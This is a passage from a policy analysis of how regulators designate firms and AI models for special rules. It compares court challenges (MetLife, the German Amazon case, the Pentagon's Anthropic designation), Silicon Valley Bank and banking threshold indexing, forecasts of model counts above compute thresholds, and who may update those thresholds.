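| Apple, Germany | 21 | Upheld, 2025 |
| Microsoft, Germany | 18 | No challenge |
| Google (search), UK | 9 | No known challenge |
| Apple and Google (mobile), UK | 9 | No known challenge |

The median German case took 15 months and the median American one 11, so speed does not explain why the German designations lasted. All of these cases took longer than the Digital Markets Act allows for designating a company above its thresholds. The British cases suggest that a statutory deadline speeds up designation, although the CMA had already studied both industries at length before the law took effect.

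The German authority did not have more lenient judges either. Collyer applied a deferential standard when she ruled against FSOC, whereas the Federal Court of Justice could examine the facts for itself and still agreed with the Cartel Office. In both countries the authority had to make the initial case for designation. Germany's reversal of the burden of proof applies only to later decisions about conduct.

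The statutory criteria seem to matter more. FSOC had to predict what would happen to the American economy if MetLife got into serious trouble, which had never happened. The Cartel Office had to establish that Amazon ran a leading marketplace, had plenty of money and data, and could influence the sellers who depended on it. Amazon could dispute the significance of these facts but not really the facts themselves. The CMA's task was somewhere in between, since it had to predict whether market power it could already observe would last another five years.

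The rules for ending a designation also differ. FSOC must reconsider each designation at least once a year, so a new administration can start releasing companies almost at once. German and British designations last five years. In Germany the period starts when the decision becomes final, so Alphabet's designation should run until early 2027 and Amazon's until 2029. A fixed term protects a designation from a change of government, but it can also keep a company under special rules after it has lost its power.

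FSOC's record suggests that the consequences of designation also affect whether firms contest it. In July 2012 it designated eight clearing houses and payment systems under another part of the same statute. None of them sued, and the designations have lasted. Much of the financial system visibly depends on each of them, so FSOC had an easier case to make. The law also lets them hold accounts at the Federal Reserve, and a company is less likely to fight a status that benefits it.

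### Discretion over AI developers

The European Commission's power to designate AI models below the compute threshold resembles the German one. The Commission has to assess what a model can do and how widely people use it, which officials can test or count. The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act would instead require a finding of imminent catastrophic risk. That is a prediction about an event without close precedent, so a developer could challenge it much as MetLife challenged FSOC's prediction, though judges may well defer more in an emergency.

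Delay is a bigger problem when officials designate a model than when they designate a company. If the compute used for the largest models grows fourfold a year, it grows more than fivefold in 15 months, the length of the median German case. A developer would probably have replaced a model before an inquiry that long ended, but a finding about the developer itself could remain useful for years.

The classified capability level in the June 2026 executive order would make a decision harder to challenge. MetLife won largely because its lawyers could compare FSOC's decision with FSOC's published guidance. A developer that disagreed with the National Security Agency's director about whether its model was "covered" could not make that comparison, because it would know neither the level nor all the evidence. A judge can read classified material in private, but the company's engineers would not be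 there to point out mistakes. Because the order's framework is voluntary, a developer might also struggle to show harm from the decision that a court could remedy. The secrecy does limited damage at present for the same reason, but it would matter much more if Congress attached compulsory duties to the classified level.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The best-documented case of officials singling out an AI developer is the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a "supply-chain risk" in March 2026. This kind of designation keeps a supplier that the military distrusts out of its systems, while the others discussed here put duties on a company because it is important. But the case shows how courts handle an official's judgement about a single AI company.

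The military had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" instead. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude as essential to national security. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March, under two statutes.

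Anthropic challenged one in a federal court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in the California case on 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The statute in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that the statute was aimed at covert acts, and that a supplier did not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

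She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps that Congress and its own regulations required. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure would do, and tell Congress which ones he had considered. He asserted that none was available, but the record did not discuss any. The regulations required a risk assessment by the official in charge of intelligence. Instead, Emil Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote the four-page assessment one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Lin concluded that the government had also unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it.

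The D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. The statute covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that the statute did not require a bad motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes that the ruling bars Anthropic's products from Defense Department work but not from the federal government as a whole.

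*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes a serious argument for the Pentagon's position. It contends that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology reserves control over lawful military uses. A commander needs to know in advance whether a system will refuse an order. That need is a stronger reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do, than to forbid contractors to use Claude in their military work. The Pentagon argued, however, that ordinary purchasing rules did not deal adequately with the risk from subcontractors.

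The difference in wording explains much of the split between the courts. Lin could compare the evidence with the terms "adversary" and "sabotage", and it did not fit them. "Manipulate", read without any requirement of bad intent, could describe a great many suppliers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), asks whether it would cover a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government customer for not paying its bills. A definition that broad lets the official choose which suppliers to exclude. But the courts also read the events differently. The D.C. Circuit found that the designation followed from the failed negotiations and not from Anthropic's public criticism, so the courts might have disagreed even if the statute had been narrower.

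Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The Pentagon took four days from public announcement to formal determination. Case-by-case judgement can therefore be very fast, but authorities in the other regimes spent much of the time gathering evidence and hearing the company's answer. Anthropic had no chance to answer before its designation took effect. The two courts then took less than seven months each, about half as long as the trial court took in the MetLife case.

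The Pentagon could not have relied on a numerical threshold, since no published figure measures whether a supplier might sabotage its own product. A threshold in a safety law would offer some protection against this kind of dispute, because officials could not apply the law to a company that had criticised them without also applying it to rivals of similar size. They could still enforce the law selectively. New York's attorney general, for example, will decide which large frontier developers to pursue for penalties.

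## Who changes the threshold as the industry changes?

In 2010 the Dodd–Frank Act imposed stricter rules on American banks with at least $50 billion of assets. By 2018 the economy had grown by more than a third in dollar terms, so a $50 billion bank was smaller relative to the economy than when Congress chose the figure. A fixed threshold usually covers more firms as an industry grows, and someone has to decide whether to raise it.

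### Silicon Valley Bank

In 2018, Congress raised the threshold at which the stricter rules automatically apply to banks to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve decide which of those rules should apply to banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. Keeping up with GDP would have raised the threshold only to about $69 billion, so most of the increase was a decision to regulate mid-sized banks less.

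Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked senators for a higher threshold in 2015, saying that banks like his did not pose systemic risks. His bank then had about $40 billion of assets. By the end of 2022 it had about $209 billion. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed it the next day. The government feared that the panic would spread to other banks, so it guaranteed all the deposits, including those above the insurance limit.

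Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led a review that appeared that April. It blamed the bank's managers and directors first. They had bought long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose, and had relied on large uninsured deposits that customers could withdraw quickly. It also found that the Fed's supervisors had been slow to see the danger and to make the bank act. Finally, it blamed the looser rules the Fed adopted in 2019 under the new law, and a policy change that had made supervisors less assertive.

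Whether the old threshold would have saved the bank is disputed. Under the earlier rules, the bank would have needed enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The review estimated that it would have been 9 percent short of this requirement in December 2022 and 17 percent short in February 2023, which would have given supervisors a clear reason to intervene. Defenders of the 2018 law reply that no such rule was designed for the loss of a quarter of deposits in a day. They also point out that the Fed's 2022 stress tests assumed falling interest rates, and so would have missed the bank's main weakness. The review claimed only that stricter rules would probably have made the bank more resilient, and the evidence does not seem to support a stronger claim.

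The Fed's method of measuring size also delayed the application of some rules. The Fed averaged a bank's assets over four quarters and then gave the bank time to adjust. Silicon Valley Bank's average passed $100 billion in 2021, but its first Fed stress test would have been in 2024. Averaging guards against one-day dips, but it also postpones supervision of a bank that triples in size in two years.

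Michelle Bowman, who succeeded Barr in 2025 and favours lighter regulation, commissioned another review of the failure. The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* reports that the review found examiners were slow to act. Barr and Bowman hold opposite views on regulation, but the reviews they oversaw both found that supervision was slow. That finding is better supported than any estimate of what a lower threshold would have achieved.

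### Raising and indexing the thresholds

The Fed plans to raise the bank thresholds again, according to Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026). Some requirements that now start at $100 billion would start near $150 billion, and the $700 billion threshold would move close to $1 trillion. The Fed can't change the thresholds in the 2018 law, which requires stress tests for banks above $100 billion and stricter standards for those above $250 billion.

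Bowman has suggested indexing the thresholds to nominal GDP, which reflects both inflation and economic growth. Reuters estimates that this could raise the top threshold to about $960 billion and the lower one to roughly $150 billion. Those are increases of 37 and 50 percent, but a single index applied from the same date should raise both by the same percentage. Unless the difference is due to rounding, the lower threshold would rise by more than indexing requires. A bank the size of Silicon Valley Bank would still be above the lower threshold.

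In a speech on 6 October, Bowman also proposed adjusting the Fed's fixed-dollar thresholds every five years. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *FRB Vice Chair For Supervision Bowman Announces Five-Region Supervisory Structure* (2026) summarises her reasoning that a fixed figure can stop reflecting the policy judgement behind it. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* reported on 1 December that the Fed was still considering the idea for regulations it controls alone. In June, two banking associations had asked for automatic indexing, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, BPI urge Fed to modernize regulatory tailoring thresholds* (2026). Williams's *Sen. Britt to introduce GOP-led indexing bill* (2026) reported a similar effort in the Senate.

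Democrats object that Congress already weakened the rules in 2018. If the Fed indexes from 2019, it will treat the thresholds it chose that year as correct and adjust them only for growth. Someone who thinks those thresholds were too high has no reason to want them indexed.

The best-known American example of automatic indexing is in merger law. Congress kept the original $15 million threshold for merger notification for 24 years, and notifications reached almost 5,000 in the 2000 fiscal year. After the threshold rose to $50 million in 2001, notifications fell to about 1,200 in 2002, although a merger boom had also ended. Since 2005 the threshold has changed each year in line with gross national product, and in 2026 it reached $133.9 million.

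Annual indexing means Congress doesn't have to revisit the figure, and companies know roughly what next year's threshold will be. But it exempts slightly larger deals each year without anyone checking whether they are harmless. A $130 million purchase could require notice in 2025 but not in 2026. If that purchase combined the only two hospitals in a town, growth in the national economy would not make it less harmful.

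South Korea allows a rough comparison of a fixed threshold with an indexed one. Its lower threshold for business groups has stayed at 5 trillion won, while its upper one changed in 2024 from 10 trillion won to 0.5% of GDP. Between 2023 and 2026, the number of groups above the lower threshold rose from 82 to 102, while the number above the upper one fell from 48 to 47. The period is short, and the upper count was already steady in the last year before indexing, but the figures fit the expectation that indexing keeps a list from growing with the economy.

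Legislators can also require regulators to adjust a threshold only after conditions have changed by a set amount. The Commission must adjust the Digital Services Act's figure of 45 million users when the EU's population has changed by at least 5 percent since 2020 or since the last adjustment. Online services therefore don't have to check a new figure every year.

A threshold that isn't indexed tends to change when Congress has a convenient bill to put the change in. In 2026 a housing law doubled the size at which a healthy bank must have a full examination every 12 months instead of every 18, from $3 billion to $6 billion (Sheppard, *Federal Reserve Expands 18-Month Examination Cycle Eligibility For Banks Under $6 Billion*, 2026). Congress had set the $3 billion figure only in 2018, and the economy had not come close to doubling since.

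### How many AI models will cross the thresholds

The same problem arises much faster in AI. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will exceed the European and American compute thresholds. The median forecasts are below, with 90 percent intervals in brackets. The counts are cumulative, so a model released in 2023 is still in the 2028 figure.

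| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

Kumar and Manning started from the total computing power available for AI, which they expected to grow about fourfold a year. They assumed developers would use 40 percent of it to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They then divided this training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the largest took about 90 percent of the compute.

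The forecast's median is 23 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024, 24 above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and 27 above 10^27 at the end of 2028. To keep covering about 25 models, a regulator would therefore have to raise the threshold tenfold every two years, whereas nominal GDP has taken decades to grow tenfold.

The forecast is hard to check because developers publish so little. Epoch counted about 30 models above 10^25 in April 2025. Its list of 33, plus another 22 that it could not rule out, is consistent with the forecast for the end of that year. Epoch estimates that at least three models, Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4, were above 10^26 by the end of 2025, which only just reaches the bottom of the forecast range. But Epoch has no compute figure for several leading models, so the true number may be higher.

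Kumar and Manning tested their method on data from 2020 to 2023, and their intervals contained every observed count. This is weaker support than a test on new data would give, because they had used data from the same years to build the model. They also warn that their database covers only notable models, which tends to make the median forecasts too low. The forecasts could be too high if developers shift computing power from very large training runs to reasoning and research, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.

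Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* cites an Epoch projection of roughly 30 notable models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts show the same trend, but a count of models overstates the number of companies with duties, because one developer might release ten of the models and some will never reach the European or American market.

### A threshold relative to the largest model

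A legislature could instead set the threshold as a fraction of the training compute used for the largest model so far. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator looks up the largest existing model every three months, and for the next three months the law covers any new model with at least a tenth as much compute. They forecast that this threshold would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90 percent intervals that range from 6 to 35 across those years. A threshold of about a third would cover a median of six to eight a year.

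The Basel Committee's cut-off for banks is relative in a similar way, so it does not have to rise when all banks grow together.

On Epoch's estimates for January 2026, the largest model was Grok 4, with 5 × 10^26 operations, which would put the relative threshold at 5 × 10^25. GPT-5 would be above it, although it is below the American threshold. But Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are already below the European threshold and would be even further below this one. A relative threshold keeps the number of covered models manageable but does not make compute a better measure of capability.

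A moving threshold also takes away some of the certainty that makes a fixed one attractive. Suppose a developer starts a five-month training run of 10^26 operations in January, when the threshold is 5 × 10^25. In February a rival releases a model that used 3 × 10^27, so in April the threshold rises to 3 × 10^26. The first developer has hired compliance staff for a model that the law may no longer cover when it comes out in June. If the law fixed each model's status at the start of training, the developer would know its duties for that run, but it still could not predict its duties for next year's runs.

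Secrecy adds to the difficulty, because a regulator can set the threshold only if developers report their largest runs, and anyone could multiply the published threshold by ten to learn how much compute the leader had used. One very large run would also raise the threshold enough to exempt many other companies' models at once. Using the fifth-largest model as the reference would reduce both problems but not remove them.

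A more basic objection is that a model's danger may not depend on its rank. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon does not become safer when a rival trains a larger one. Kumar and Manning acknowledge that the choice depends partly on whether risk comes from a model's absolute compute or its closeness to the frontier.

### Why the threshold may need to fall

As more companies can afford large training runs, a fixed threshold covers more models, which is a reason to raise it. But there is also a reason to lower it, because developers learn to get the same capability from less compute. Mertens and colleagues estimated a 7.5-fold improvement in shared methods, or roughly threefold a year.

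Suppose efficiency keeps improving threefold a year and the largest training run keeps growing fourfold a year. The next table shows where a threshold that starts at 10^26 would have to be in later years, depending on what legislators want to keep constant.

| What stays constant | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Number of operations | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Capability of a typical model at the threshold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
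| Distance from the largest model | 4 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |

After two years, the threshold that tracks the largest model is 144 times the one that tracks capability, so no single update can do both. If legislators fear that a model with a particular ability will help terrorists, they should lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient. If they mainly want early warning of new abilities, they should raise it as the largest models grow. Raising it may also make sense if defences have improved, for example because software companies have fixed the weaknesses that last year's models could find.

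The amount of compute needed for a model to be covered would have fallen over time under one version of California's vetoed SB 1047 and risen under another. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the two versions. The May 2024 version also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As methods improved, it would have covered models trained with less and less compute. The final version replaced this clause with the $100 million cost test. Computing power tends to get cheaper, so $100 million would have bought a larger training run each year. If prices fell by 30 percent a year, the same money would buy almost three times as many operations after three years.

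A low threshold is easier to keep if it serves only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose, but the regulator would still need enough staff to read a growing number of reports.

### Who has the power to update

The European Union, California and the drafters of the FRONTIER Act have made different choices about who may change the threshold.

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Timing |
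|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | Up or down | When technology requires it |
| California's SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Up or down | A review every year |
| FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary of Commerce | Up only | A review at least every two years |

The Commission changes the threshold through a "delegated act", which amends technical parts of a law without a full new vote. The Parliament and the Council normally have three months to object, and can extend that by another three. The AI Act requires the Commission to take account of better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators, so that it relies less on compute if compute becomes a poor guide.

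California's Department of Technology can only recommend new definitions, and its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. This keeps the legislature in control of which companies have duties, but a recommendation has no effect until the legislature passes a new law and the governor signs it.

The FRONTIER Act, which is before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending. Changes would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. The Under Secretary would have to choose figures that cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the others, and would also have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. But those advances are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the bill does not allow.

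This restriction lets a company below the threshold invest without worrying that an official will suddenly bring it under the law, and it means only Congress can extend federal duties to new companies. But if the Under Secretary raised the threshold too far, it is unclear whether a successor could lower it again. Congress would probably have to act, at a time when dangerous models had become cheaper to train. The drafters could reduce this risk by letting the Under Secretary lower a threshold for a limited period, such as a year, after which the change would lapse unless Congress approved it.

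The bill must still become law before anyone can use the power. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will control both chambers in January. If Congress starts again on the bill then, Democrats may reconsider the one-way rule.

### Legislature or agency

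*Legal Considerations* gives the usual reasons for having an agency update the threshold: agencies can employ specialists, and they can generally change a regulation more easily than Congress can amend a statute. But a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is harder to challenge in court. Congress can combine the two by defining the class of models in general terms and letting an agency set the exact figure.

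American agencies can be slow, however. They normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments, answer them and wait at least 30 days after publishing the final rule before it takes effect. Getting from the proposal to the final rule can take several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If the largest training run grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so a new threshold could be out of date before it took effect. An agency can skip some steps for "good cause", as the Commerce Department did in October 2023 when it waived the waiting period for a rule on chip exports to China. Congress could also allow a shorter procedure for threshold updates alone.

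A 2024 Supreme Court decision made it more important for Congress to explicitly give agencies the power to change a threshold. Federal judges used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* they decide for themselves what the statute means. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* gives the example of a law on the energy efficiency of "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy counted motors of up to 3 horsepower as small, and manufacturers sued because they thought those above 1 horsepower were too big. The department won in 2011 because its reading was reasonable, but today it would have to persuade the judges that its reading was the better one.

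An explicit power to change a compute figure should survive such a challenge. But it may not let the agency replace compute with a different measure, and that power could matter more. In the 1990s the American government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined by millions of theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly. Eventually the measure stopped working, partly because buyers could connect many ordinary processors, and for several years the controls had little effect.

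Maldonado wants to avoid that outcome by having the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on capability, consult companies about it, and update it regularly. This would let officials change the test as well as the number. But companies would have a strong interest in which abilities the test measured. The center would probably also need a compute threshold to decide which models to test, and someone would still have to update that threshold.
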